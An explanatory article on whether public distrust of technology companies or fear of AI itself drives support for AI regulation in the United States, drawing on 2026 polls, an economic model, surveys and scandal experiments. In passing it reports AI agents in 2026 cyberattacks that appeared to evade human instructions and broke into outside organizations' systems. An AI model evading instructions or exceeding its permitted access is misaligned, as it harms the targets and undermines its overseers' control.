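# Distrust of Technology Companies as a Political Force for AI Regulation, Compared with Safety-Driven Advocacy

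## Two cases for regulating AI: distrust of the companies and fear of the technology

Distrust of technology companies is the belief that large technology firms will put profit or power above the public's interest unless someone forces them not to. It is one of two main reasons people in the United States give for wanting the government to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). The other is fear of the technology itself, especially that very capable AI systems could help someone cause a catastrophe or could escape human control. Distrust is the more common motive, but the smaller group of people who campaign to prevent catastrophe is better organized.

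People who distrust AI companies and people who fear the technology both want rules, so they look alike in a poll or at a town meeting. But they disagree about what has gone wrong, and therefore about what a good law would contain. Public anger at the companies might win the rules that campaigners who fear catastrophe want, or even a halt to the development of the most capable systems, but it might also lead to very different rules.

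### The two arguments

People who distrust AI companies argue from the companies' conduct that outside rules are needed. A firm that sells AI gains by releasing products quickly, while other people suffer much of the harm those products do. Companies also tend to break promises of self-restraint once keeping them becomes expensive. In the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), Alvanetta Alexander, a nurse in Georgia who uses AI at work, said of companies asked to police themselves that "largely they regulate toward their own interest". People who argue this way usually have social media in mind, but they can point to AI as well. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) contrasts two appearances before Congress by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In 2023 he called for regulation of AI, and in May 2025, by Brookings' account, he saw no need for it.

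The safety case is based on what the technology may become able to do. Developers keep making AI systems more capable, though they can't predict or control everything those systems do. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that during 2026 some of the best-known AI companies disclosed cyberattacks by AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that seemed to be evading human instructions. A much more capable system could do irreversible damage, either because someone used it as a weapon or because its operators lost control of it. A company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals, so a rule has to bind all of them. This argument doesn't depend on companies being greedy or dishonest, because a conscientious company could also lose control of its system.

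Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research center critical of the technology industry, argues for regulation out of distrust of the companies and relies little on fear of the technology. "I'm not convinced that AI is associated with progress in every instance," she said in an interview in 2023, the year her institute published a framework called "Zero Trust AI Governance". She wants lawmakers to stop relying on the companies' goodwill, and her reasons would hold even if AI turned out to be a fairly ordinary product.

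The opposite combination, trust in a company and fear of the technology, is easiest to see among people who run AI laboratories. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that leaders of companies that develop frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. An executive who says this and stays in the job presumably trusts their own laboratory a good deal but fears what the whole industry is building. A customer or employee who admires a laboratory can hold the same view.

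West would interpret such a call differently. She noted that when OpenAI asked for regulation, it asked for rules on "artificial general intelligence" (a still hypothetical system that could match people at most kinds of work) or on models above some threshold of capability. Such rules don't affect anything the company already sells, and she thinks companies support them to head off bolder reform. To someone who fears catastrophe, a threshold makes sense because it puts the burden on the few systems that could cause one. Supporters of regulation can therefore disagree about whether the same clause in a bill is a loophole or the bill's main purpose.

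### The movements behind them

Journalists and campaigners call the public and political backlash against large technology firms the *techlash*, and usually date it from about 2017. Its grievances have changed over time. *Rage Against The Machine* (Gartside and Elliott, 2026), an article for the British political magazine *The House*, lists ruined childhoods, rising energy and water costs and, increasingly, lost jobs.

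Writing for the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, David Dagan recalls that observers once expected the techlash to bring corporate break-ups, merger bans and utility-style regulation. The results were more modest: the European Union passed laws on data protection and the conduct of large platforms, the Biden administration took Amazon, Google and Meta to court over competition, and private plaintiffs and state attorneys general filed many lawsuits against social media companies. The United States still had no comprehensive policy framework for AI when Dagan wrote.

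Some critics conclude that the techlash never had deep public support. Dagan cites the investor Erik Torenberg, who sees it as a fight between the media and the technology industry in which the public took little part. Dagan contrasts this view with a 2024 Pew Research Center study, which found that about half of Americans wanted more regulation of technology companies and nearly 80 percent thought social media companies had too much power. Both observations can be true, because many people can hold an opinion that very few of them act on.

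*Safety-driven advocacy* means campaigning for AI rules on the grounds that advanced AI could cause catastrophe through misuse or loss of human control. It usually seeks *safety measures*, which are rules meant to lower that risk, such as required testing, outside audits, incident reporting or limits on training (the computing process that produces a model). Some campaigners want a *pause*, meaning a halt or an agreed slowdown in developing the most capable systems. The Los Angeles Times reports that President Trump opposes slowing down because he worries China would gain an advantage.

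A pause is different from a *data center moratorium*, a temporary ban on approving or building the large computing facilities that AI uses. Gartside and Elliott counted twelve American states that were considering such moratoriums and more than 50 towns, cities and counties that had passed them. A company blocked in one county can build in another and keep training models in its existing facilities.

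### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

The strongest recent figure on distrust comes from *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026), which reports an October 2026 survey of 2,980 Americans from a nationally representative panel. Seventy-one percent said they did not trust big technology companies "at all" to do what is in society's best interest. The question was about data center development, so the answers may partly reflect local disputes over power and water, and do not cleanly measure trust in AI companies generally.

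In the same survey, 76 percent said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 86 percent of Democrats, 68 percent of Republicans and 73 percent of people who use AI every day. If everyone answered both questions, at least 47 percent of the sample must have both expressed total distrust of the companies on data centers and wanted more AI regulation, because the two shares add up to 147 percent. This overlap does not establish whether the distrust causes the desire for regulation.

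Respondents did not think much better of the national government, and 59 percent had no trust at all in it on data centers. By the same arithmetic, at least 35 percent wanted more AI regulation from a government they did not trust at all on data centers. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) may help explain this. Its respondents, also surveyed in October, most trusted independent experts outside the government and the AI industry to regulate AI.

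Other pollsters worded their questions about regulation differently and got broadly similar answers. Navigator Research found that 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, and 12 percent wanted less. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution interviewed 1,000 likely Georgia voters by telephone from October 7 to 15 and asked them to choose between more government regulation and companies regulating themselves. Nearly seven in ten chose government regulation, as did 61 percent of Republicans. None of these answers required respondents to sacrifice anything, and respondents could take "regulation" to mean anything from labels on fake videos to limits on training.

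*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults conducted by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research from September 24 to 28, 2026. Sixty-four percent said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8 percent said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was about right. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and a similar share said the same about protecting workers. Because respondents could rate every priority as important, these answers don't necessarily show mass support for the safety case.

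An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October asked about particular dangers, which makes it more useful for telling the two cases apart. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra* puts the sample at more than 2,500. The results, in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, show these shares of Americans seeing a "high risk" of each outcome from the growth of AI:

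- AI hacking secure computer systems: 73 percent
- the elimination of many jobs: 65 percent
- people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI: 62 percent
- increasing economic inequality: 54 percent
- human extinction: 33 percent

A third of Americans see a high risk of extinction from AI, which is a large share for a fear that sounded like science fiction a few years ago, but it is still the smallest share on the list. In the same poll, 57 percent called AI bad for society, so at least 24 percent of Americans think AI is harmful without seeing a high risk of extinction. A campaign that talks only about extinction leaves those people out, but focusing only on jobs may not produce any safety measures.

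### Why support is not priority

None of these figures shows how many people would base their vote on the issue. The Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig et al., 2026) reports that 84 percent of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote in the November 2026 congressional elections. In an AP-NORC poll covered in KSAT's *Frustrated with Trump, voters overwhelmingly want change in Washington* (2026), about eight in ten voters placed the economy or the cost of living among their top issues, about two-thirds included health care, and a similar share included the war in Iran. Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to prioritize AI but rank it below inflation and the economy. Data centers may be an exception, because The Straits Times' *From affordability to AI, the Issues driving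 the US Midterms* (2026) lists them among voters' top concerns, alongside health care and immigration.

Political scientists use the word *salience* for how much an issue matters to voters relative to other issues, as distinct from which side they take on it. An issue can lose salience even when voters' positions on it stay the same. In the month after the attacks of September 11, 2001, 46 percent of Americans told Gallup that terrorism was their top concern, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (2026). In August 2026, less than 1 percent did. Nearly all Americans almost certainly still want the government to prevent terrorist attacks, but they think about terrorism far less.

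Support for AI regulation seems to be largely *latent opinion*, meaning views that voters hold but do not act on until an event draws attention to them. A legislator can vote against such views with little political risk, particularly when the companies on the other side are paying close attention. That can change after a *focusing event*, such as a disaster or a scandal, which suddenly puts a problem on the political agenda. The attention fades, so reformers get only a *policy window*, a short period in which a law that opponents used to block can pass. They also need a *policy entrepreneur*, a person or group with a prepared proposal who pushes it through while the window is open. A draft bill can wait years for a window, and the window can close unused if no bill is ready.

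A focusing event does not always lead to a law. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, the cyberattacks of 2026 intensified the debate over AI. In late September, Trump and leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord, which Trump described as a way for the companies to "self-police".

### A four-part test

Brookings describes a reform cycle that has repeated itself with cars, television and the internet: promoters praise a new technology, problems accumulate, the public calls for intervention and policymakers typically respond. That is the optimistic account of distrust, and it may well be right over several decades. It runs together steps that can fail separately. A political force that is to protect people from a danger has to do four things:

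1. Create demand. People who would otherwise be indifferent must come to want a rule.
2. Make the demand matter to politicians. Officeholders must expect to pay for ignoring it, in votes or in some other way.
3. Get law passed. Supporters must carry a bill past organized opposition, and the law must then survive vetoes, lawsuits and repeal.
4. Get law that addresses the danger in question.

The same test applies to safety-driven advocacy, which starts with proposals that fit the danger but has far fewer people demanding them.

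Credit is hard to assign at the third step. Congress passed a ban on the video app TikTok, but Dagan attributes the ban to national-security motives and adds that Trump later voided it. A law restraining a technology company is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that distrust of such companies can produce laws.

The fourth step depends on which danger one has in mind. Europe's data protection rules gave users more control over their information, though they also led to many pop-up windows. For someone worried about companies exploiting personal data, the rules are at least a partial success. But they do not require anyone to test whether a new model could help a terrorist or evade its operators.

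## Does distrust make people want regulation, and what does fear of AI add?

Many Americans both distrust technology companies and want AI regulated, but the two opinions could share another cause, such as a general unease about where technology is heading. Economists have theorized that distrust of business creates demand for regulation. Survey researchers have found this link for AI in some measures but not in others, and fear of AI has so far predicted support for regulation better than distrust has.

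### Why people might want rules from a government they distrust

People in countries with corrupt governments often want the government to do more, which seems perverse. Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010), in *Regulation and Distrust*, explain it with a simple mathematical model of a society in which some people are "civic" and others are not. The model has four steps:

1. Families raise each child to be civic or uncivic. An uncivic person who starts a business harms everyone else, for example by polluting or by selling risky goods. A civic owner harms nobody.
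2. People learn how much they would earn from a business, which is somewhere between 0 and 1. They then vote on whether to regulate who may start one. If they vote against regulation, everyone starts a business.
3. If they vote for regulation, officials decide who may start. The officials come from the same population as everyone else and cannot tell civic applicants from uncivic ones. A civic official turns everyone away to be safe, while an uncivic official lets in anyone who pays a bribe.
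4. Civic applicants refuse to pay. Uncivic applicants pay if they would earn more than the bribe. The bribe that brings officials the most money is 1/2, so only the more productive half of uncivic applicants pay it.

Let α be the share of people who are civic, and e the harm each uncivic business does. The economists assume that e is greater than 1, so an uncivic business always does more harm than good. Leaving aside a tiny bonus that they give civic owners to break ties, society's output after subtracting the harm is:

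- without regulation: 1/2 − (1 − α)e
- with regulation: ½(1 − α)²(3/4 − e)

Without regulation, the average business earns 1/2, and the uncivic share, 1 − α, harms everyone. With regulation, a business opens only when an uncivic applicant meets an uncivic official, which happens (1 − α)² of the time, and only half of those applicants find the bribe worth paying. Their businesses earn 3/4 on average, and each does harm e. The bribes don't change the total because they only move money from one person to another.

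Suppose e is 1.5. If nobody is civic, output is −1 without regulation and about −0.4 with it. Every official in this society takes bribes, but people are still better off with regulation because the bribes keep out half of the harmful businesses. If 90 percent of people are civic, output is 0.35 without regulation and roughly zero with it, so voters should oppose regulation. They switch from supporting regulation to opposing it when about 63 percent of people are civic.

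A complete ban on business would bring output to zero, which is better than −0.4, so people in the corrupt society want even tighter control than they have. Aghion and colleagues write, "Government is bad, but business is worse." That may describe the many Americans who have no trust in the national government on data centers but still want it to regulate AI more.

In these formulas, the harm voters expect from unregulated business is (1 − α)e. Voters who distrust companies believe that 1 − α is large, and those who fear the technology believe that e is large. Because the two numbers multiply, each belief makes the other matter more. If e doubles from 1.5 to 3, voters want regulation until about 82 percent of people are civic, instead of 63 percent. Voters might therefore want to regulate AI laboratories but not furniture makers, even if they trust both equally.

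In the model, civic owners do no harm, so complete trust removes any reason to regulate. The safety case doesn't quite fit, though, because it does not depend on companies being dishonest.

### What the comparison of countries shows

Aghion and colleagues tested the theory on up to 57 countries, using data from the World Values Survey. Countries where more people say "you need to be very careful in dealing with people" require more official steps to open a business, and distrust accounts for about a third of the variation in the number of steps. The result is similar for distrust of companies. After adjusting for income, education and population, countries where the share of people with no confidence at all in major companies is ten percentage points higher require about 16 percent more steps. The pattern does not hold among poor countries, partly because some formerly communist countries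 combine high distrust with light regulation.

If distrust and regulation are correlated, either could cause the other. In the model, regulation discourages civic behavior because civic people can no longer open businesses, while uncivic people collect and pay bribes. A society can settle into either trust with little regulation or distrust with heavy regulation, and each state sustains itself.

Answers about what people want are therefore more useful than counts of existing rules. Roughly 92 percent of Russians wanted the government to control wages by law, compared with less than half of people in Nordic and English-speaking countries. Within countries, too, people who distrusted companies were more likely to think competition harmful, and people who distrusted others wanted the government to take more responsibility for providing for people. These within-country comparisons adjust for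 age, sex, education and income, and make it less likely that differences between countries explain the whole pattern.

This is decent evidence that distrust is linked to support for government control. It is weaker evidence about AI, since wage controls and business permits have little in common with testing a model for dangerous abilities. The United States is also one of the trusting, lightly regulated countries in these data, so the theory does not obviously apply there. The best reason to think it might is that researchers have found similar links for particular industries. For example, people who distrust the fossil fuel industry are more likely to support rules on fossil fuels.

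### Trust in AI companies and support for slowing AI

The most direct American evidence comes from *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed 1,098 responses to a nationally representative survey from May to July 2023. Respondents rated their agreement with various policies from 1 to 7, and the paper averaged these ratings into two scores.

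The score for slowing AI covers public campaigns and government regulation to slow AI development. The score for banning advanced AI covers bans on developing AI smarter than humans, on data centers large enough to train it, and on developing sentience in AI. The average score was 4.79 for slowing AI and 4.71 for banning advanced AI, both somewhat above the neutral point of 4.

The measure of trust in AI companies combined three questions: how much respondents trusted the companies, whether they trusted the makers of large language models to put safety over profits, and whether they trusted an AI's creators to control all its current and future versions. The measure of perceived risk averaged agreement with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, that it may harm the respondent, that it may harm people in the United States, and that it may harm future generations.

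The table shows how much support differs between people one standard deviation (SD, a measure of how widely answers spread) apart on each attitude. The scale points are the results multiplied by the SD of each score (1.56 for slowing and 1.63 for bans).

| One SD more of | Support for slowing AI | Support for banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies, without perceived risk in the analysis | −0.27 SD (−0.42 points) | −0.11 SD (−0.18 points) |
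| Trust in AI companies, with perceived risk in the analysis | −0.14 SD (−0.22 points) | +0.05 SD (+0.08 points), not significant |
| Perceived risk | +0.49 SD (+0.76 points) | +0.59 SD (+0.96 points) |

All of these figures adjust for demographics, exposure to AI, trust in government and trust in AI technologies such as chatbots. People who distrust the companies are more likely to want AI slowed, which fits the theory, but the difference is modest. The full range of trust, about 3.3 SDs, corresponds to a difference of only about 1.4 points on the scale for slowing AI. Adjusting for perceived risk as well reduces this to about 0.7 points, while the full range of perceived risk corresponds to about 2.8 points.

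Adding perceived risk to the analysis also increases the share of variation it explains, from 28 to 46 percent for support for slowing AI and from 20 to 46 percent for support for bans.

The link between distrust and support for bans looks especially weak. When Bullock and colleagues repeated the analysis with a simpler measure of trust in government, trust in companies had no significant relationship with support for bans, even before they added perceived risk. Its relationship with support for slowing AI remained significant in every version. Distrust of companies may therefore be enough to make people want the industry to slow down, but not enough to make them want a technology banned.

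### Why these figures do not settle the matter

Distrust may increase support for regulation partly by causing fear. Someone who comes to believe that a laboratory cuts corners on testing might conclude that its products are dangerous, and for that reason want the government to slow it down. An analysis that compares only people with equal perceptions of risk excludes this effect, although this is how one would expect distrust to work. If it does work this way, the larger figure, 0.27, is closer to the full effect of distrust on support for slowing AI, and the smaller one, 0.14, leaves out about half of it.

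The researchers lean toward this reading for bans, suggesting that trust in companies may matter mostly through its effect on perceived risk. People who trusted AI companies less did tend to perceive more risk (the correlation was −0.39). But fear of AI could also lead people to lose trust in the companies building it, in which case even the larger figure would exaggerate the effect of distrust. The survey measured attitudes only once, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

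Distrust of companies and fear of AI are hard to separate in the survey for two other reasons. One of the three questions about trust in companies is whether creators can control their systems, and people may answer "no" as much from fear of the technology as from suspicion of the firm. The analysis also holds trust in AI technologies constant. If people distrust chatbots because they distrust the companies that make them, that adjustment removes part of the effect of distrusting companies. Without any adjustments, the correlation between trust in companies and support for slowing AI was −0.41.

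The measure of perceived risk doesn't match the safety case either. Only one of its four statements mentions extinction, and respondents agreed with that one least (3.86 on average, compared with 5.07 for harm to future generations). Someone who worries about fraud or surveillance could score high. The result supports the claim that people who expect AI to hurt someone want to restrain it, which is much weaker than the claim that fear of catastrophe leads the public to want regulation.

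The data are also old for this subject. Respondents answered within about a year of ChatGPT's release, when few could have had a settled view of AI companies. By 2026 they had much more information about these companies, and the relationship may have strengthened or weakened.

### A newer survey that cuts against the premise

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a much larger survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, conducted in December 2025. Respondents rated their agreement with the statement "AI requires regulation" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 5.28 overall and 5.40 in the United States. Respondents also rated their confidence in technology companies.

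People with low confidence in technology companies did not agree more strongly that AI requires regulation, although they should if distrust creates demand for it. After adjusting for other attitudes and for country, people with high trust scored 0.13 points higher than people with low trust, a difference that could easily be chance. When the researchers counted only whether respondents agreed at all (a score of 5 or more), the odds of agreeing were about 30 percent higher among people with high trust, a statistically significant difference. People who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than people who saw it as an opportunity.

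The data here do not show that distrust increases support for regulation, even indirectly through fear of AI. People who trusted technology companies more did perceive less risk, much as in the American data. But the unadjusted correlation between trust and support for regulation was just 0.04. If distrust raised support through fear, this correlation should be negative, unless something else cancels out the effect.

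The two studies probably got different results largely because their questions differed. "AI requires regulation" is a mild statement that even people who admire technology companies can agree with, perhaps because they expect sensible rules to help the industry. Slowing or banning AI would plainly hurt the companies. Support for regulation in the newer survey also rose with education, income and knowledge of AI, which suggests that many people who agreed were thinking of orderly oversight rather than restraint. Distrust might then predict support for tough measures without predicting support for regulation in general.

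The survey's design and the way people answered it might also explain the result. About 39 percent of respondents failed a demanding attention check, and inattentive answers tend to hide real relationships. Some people also choose high numbers whatever the question, which would push the correlation between trust and support upward. The estimates pool seven very different countries, so distrust might still matter in the United States. Even so, the survey is large and recent, and anyone who claims that distrust drives demand for AI regulation needs to explain why the expected relationship did not appear in it.

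Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment that bears on motives. Each respondent compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at people's safety or at innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

A safety aim raised the chance that respondents chose a proposal by about 12.5 percentage points, while having governments rather than firms write the rules raised it by only 2.9 points. In the United States, the figures were 16.8 and 2.8 points. If distrust of the companies were people's main reason for wanting regulation, one would expect them to care much more about keeping companies from writing the rules. Many respondents may have had a low opinion of both governments and firms. "Safety" in these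 proposals also meant protection from any AI harm, including job losses and biased policing, so the result does not show support specifically for measures against catastrophe.

Distrust did affect whom people wanted in charge. Respondents with less trust in technology companies preferred government authority more strongly, although even those with more trust slightly preferred it. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) cites a 2024 study of American adults with a matching result, in which people with more trust in technology corporations preferred to let them regulate themselves. The Georgia poll gave likely voters the same choice between government regulation and self-regulation, which is where distrust has the clearest influence.

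In the experiment, respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs cared about 9 points more than others about having governments write the rules, and less about safety by a similar amount. The comparison was unplanned, so it needs confirmation. If it holds up, concern about who regulates is strongest among the well-off, which complicates the picture of a populist public with a grievance against the companies. A campaign aimed at everyone else would then do better to talk about protection from harm.

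### Distrust of the government as a counterforce

Companies that oppose a bill can argue that the government would do a bad job of regulating, and many voters will believe it even if they don't trust the companies. How much this argument weakens demand for regulation depends on what people mean when they say they distrust the government.

The economists' model covers only one kind of distrust. Its officials are corrupt, but people want regulation because those officials still keep out some harmful businesses. If officials could stop nobody, people would have no reason to ask for regulation. Voters who think regulators are corrupt may therefore still want regulation, but they probably won't if they think regulators are powerless.

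Bullock and colleagues' results are consistent with this distinction. Their main measure of trust in government combines one question about trust with two about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. People who scored one standard deviation higher on this measure were 0.36 points more supportive of slowing AI and 0.33 points more supportive of bans, before controlling for perceived risk. With the trust question alone, the differences shrank to about 0.14 and 0.15 points. The relationship seems to come mostly from the belief that governments can regulate AI, and less from trust in them.

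Someone who distrusts both the companies and the government therefore has reasons both to support and to oppose regulation. By the main measure, a person whose trust in both is one SD below average would score only 0.06 points above average on slowing AI (0.42 − 0.36) and 0.15 points below average on bans (0.18 − 0.33). On these figures, general distrust of institutions adds almost no demand for restricting AI.

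People who distrust both companies and governments are probably less evenly balanced than that arithmetic suggests, because it assumes they have average trust in AI itself. Respondents who distrusted both usually distrusted chatbots and robots too, and each standard deviation less trust in the technology went with 0.58 points more support for slowing it. Distrust of government by itself seems to reduce support for restrictions, but in practice it comes with other kinds of distrust that increase that support. Without any adjustments, people who said they trusted governments less supported slowing AI more.

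In the seven-country survey, trust in government had no significant relationship with agreement that AI requires regulation. As with trust in companies, it affected who people thought should write the rules, and those with more confidence in their government favored government authority more strongly. Distrust of the government may therefore divide supporters of regulation over who should regulate more than it reduces support. Navigator Research found that Americans most trust independent experts to regulate AI, so a law that relied on outside auditors might attract people who don't want either a federal agency or the companies to do the job, although none of these surveys tested such a law against the alternatives.

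### What experiments with messages add

Surveys can show that fearful people want regulation, but it takes an experiment to find out whether making people more fearful changes their views on it. The answer matters to campaigners, who have to decide whether to talk about extinction or about harms people can already see. Some critics of the safety movement have warned that talking about extinction draws attention away from those existing harms.

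Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether dramatic warnings about AI make people worry less about its current problems. DIZH, a digitalization program of Zurich's universities, describes three online experiments that compared the effects of different portrayals of AI risk on more than 10,000 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. People who encountered dramatic warnings remained just as ready to worry about current problems. In her own summary, Hoes added that participants consistently gave priority to present threats such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

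A campaigner can apparently warn of catastrophe without making the public indifferent to what AI companies are doing now, which helps anyone who hopes to combine the two cases for regulation. The essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* uses the result to support a broader claim, that concern about one danger from AI usually accompanies concern about others. The experiments support a narrower claim. If a warning about extinction doesn't change how much people worry about biased software, the two worries don't compete, but they don't necessarily reinforce each other either. People can also be concerned about a danger without wanting a law against it.

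Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, go further and argue that campaigners should stop leading with extinction because it has not produced sustained mobilization. Their explanation is psychological: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and find nothing in an extinction scenario that resembles their own lives. They report that concern rises when messages deal with nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, and that a test on 1,063 respondents supported this.

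That recommendation is plausible, and it agrees with polls in which far more Americans saw a high risk of job losses than of extinction. But it comes from people who work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations and who set out to improve campaigning, so a replication by researchers with no stake in the result would be valuable. The test was also about a tenth the size of the Zurich experiments. And someone alarmed by a message about chatbots and loneliness has no particular reason to support limits on training.

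An older experiment by Heinrich and Witko (2024), cited by Bullock and colleagues, measured support for regulation itself. Describing AI as a replacement for workers increased that support, but only among people who knew more about technology. If that is typical, talking about jobs may do less to build support for regulation among the people who know least about AI.

All of these experiments compare one kind of harm with another. They don't compare a dangerous technology with a dishonest company, and a lost job can be the fault of either. To find out what distrust contributes, a researcher would have to tell some people about a company's misconduct and others about a danger that no company intended, then compare their support for the same rule. Experiments on news coverage of corporate scandals come closest to this.

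## How corporate scandals turn distrust into demand for rules

Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee, political scientists at Oxford and Harvard, spent about a decade studying what people want from their governments after they learn of wrongdoing by a large company. In *Billionaire Backlash* (2026), they argue that a corporate scandal can turn vague distrust into a demand that politicians find hard to ignore, and can lead to laws that lobbyists had been blocking. Experiments support the early steps of this argument better than the later ones. The whole sequence was tested in 2026, when AI companies' agents broke into the computer systems of outside organizations.

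### From a revealed wrong to a law

One of the book's main examples is the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, which tightened regulation of American banks after the 2008 financial crisis. The crisis alone had not been enough to get the law passed. Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026) recounts that in April 2010, Republican senators were using the filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote, to extract concessions that would weaken the bill.

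On April 27, Senator Carl Levin questioned executives of the investment bank Goldman Sachs for 11 hours. His staff had found internal emails in which employees used crude words for investments the bank was selling to its clients. When Levin asked the chief financial officer how he felt about this, he replied that it was unfortunate to have that on email. The filibuster collapsed within days, and the bill became law within three months. Republicans still disliked the bill, but Culpepper told Grossmann (2026), in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, that they did not want to go on television and say they were in favor of Goldman Sachs.

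Culpepper and Lee find much the same sequence in other cases, including privacy laws in Europe and California:

1. Many people hold a latent opinion, for example that big companies get away with too much, but more pressing issues crowd it out.
2. Someone reveals that a particular company has broken a law or a widely shared norm.
3. News organizations cover the story heavily, so people hear about it and know that others have heard about it too.
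4. The coverage makes people angry.
5. Angry people want stricter rules and, just as important, care more about getting them. The salience of the issue rises.
6. Politicians begin to expect that blocking a bill will cost them something, which opens a policy window.
7. A policy entrepreneur pushes a prepared proposal through before the anger fades.

A scandal depends on wrongdoing as much as on harm. By 2010 the financial crisis had hurt millions of people, but it was complicated and had many causes. The Goldman Sachs emails gave the public a culprit and a simple moral story. An accident with an AI system could likewise do a lot of damage without becoming a scandal if nobody seems to have behaved badly.

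The details of a law come from people who have usually worked on a proposal for years and lost many fights over it, not from public anger. Culpepper told Kempf (2026), in *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy*, that he and Lee see populism as a way of disciplining politicians, not as "the source of policy detail". If anger at AI companies opened a policy window, the resulting law would depend heavily on whose draft was ready. It could require testing of frontier models or deal with electricity prices.

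Culpepper also expects governments to regulate too much at such moments. He accepts this as a drawback of correcting a system that companies dominate the rest of the time, and he thinks governments will roll back the bad rules later. Kempf objected that governments often leave bad rules in place and add new ones.

Governments can roll back good rules too. In 2018, the first Trump administration exempted more banks from some of Dodd–Frank's requirements, including Silicon Valley Bank, which ran into a crisis in 2023. Safety rules might be especially vulnerable to rollback, because a year without a catastrophe looks the same whether or not a rule prevented one.

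### The Cambridge Analytica experiment

*In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) tests the steps from news coverage to anger, salience and support for regulation. The study surveyed people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in March 2023, then invited them back ten days later for a second survey in which they read an article. Both surveys were completed by 3,986 people, roughly 1,000 in each country.

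The researchers randomly assigned participants to read one of two articles. One was based on real press coverage of the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, and described how a political consultancy had gained access to private information on as many as 87 million Facebook users, which it could use to target voters. The other was a neutral article about an ordinary retailer (Office Depot in the American version).

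Participants then used a scale of 1 to 5 to rate four statements about regulating technology companies. One statement was about whether they wanted more regulation even if it meant fewer inventions like the iPhone, a tradeoff that most polls on AI regulation leave out.

In all four countries, people who read about the scandal wanted more regulation than those who did not. The difference was 0.32 points in the United States and 0.10 in the United Kingdom. The differences in France and Germany were not statistically distinguishable from either. The researchers had expected no effect in the United States, where the big technology companies have their headquarters.

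The effect on salience was larger. People who had read about the scandal rated the regulation of technology companies as more important to them personally, by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.55 points in the United States and France. This is encouraging for people hoping to turn distrust into law, because Americans already say they want AI regulated but rarely treat it as a priority.

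Conservatives responded about as strongly as progressives. Among centrists and conservatives who read about the scandal, the share who strongly supported regulation (an average score above 4) rose from 36 percent before the experiment to 50 percent afterward. Among progressives, it rose from 53 to 63 percent. These figures probably overstate the effect, because they don't subtract any change among those who read the neutral article and because a small shift in scores can move many people above 4.

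### How much of the effect is anger?

Reading about the scandal raised anger by 1.58 points, far more than it changed anything else. Each additional point of anger was associated with 0.144 points more support for regulation, so the rise in anger would account for about 0.23 points more support (1.58 × 0.144). Culpepper and colleagues conclude that anger accounts for more than 99 percent of the scandal's effect on support for regulation, on salience and on willingness to take part in politics.

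That seems too strong, at least for salience. Each point of anger was associated with 0.194 points more salience, so anger would account for about 0.31 points of the 0.44-point increase the researchers observed, or only 70 percent. They also randomized what people read, not how angry they felt, so some participants may have become angry because they had decided the issue was important.

The article also mentioned that Facebook's parent company, Meta, had escaped legal liability. The researchers acknowledge that this detail alone could have affected the answers. People may have been reacting to Meta's escape from punishment as much as to the misuse of data.

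Scandals apparently win new supporters for regulation more than they move existing ones. The article raised support for regulation by 0.316 points among people who had reported little anger at technology companies in the first survey, and by 0.125 points among those who were already angry. Distrust of the companies was already widespread by October 2026, so a new scandal may have fewer people left to win over than Cambridge Analytica did in 2023, though it could still make the rest care more.

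The evidence on political action is weaker. Participants said how likely they were to protest, sign a petition, contact a representative or look for more information about technology policy during the coming year. Reading about the scandal raised these intentions significantly in Germany and the United States, but not in France or the United Kingdom. Participants may also not act on their stated intentions.

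Culpepper and colleagues add that the people who came to care more about the issue had been politically inactive on it, trusted the government less and felt more powerless against big business. They take this as a sign that scandals engage voters who normally pay little attention. They may be right, but people who start with unusually low scores tend to score higher the second time whatever happens in between. Because the comparison includes only people who read the scandal article, it doesn't separate the scandal's effect from this tendency.

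### Bank scandals and smaller effects

An earlier and much larger study, *Banklash* by Culpepper, Jung and Lee, found smaller effects. It recruited 27,673 people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States in early 2020. About 17,500 returned for an experiment in which some read about a real scandal at a large bank in their country, such as Wells Fargo's predatory treatment of its American customers.

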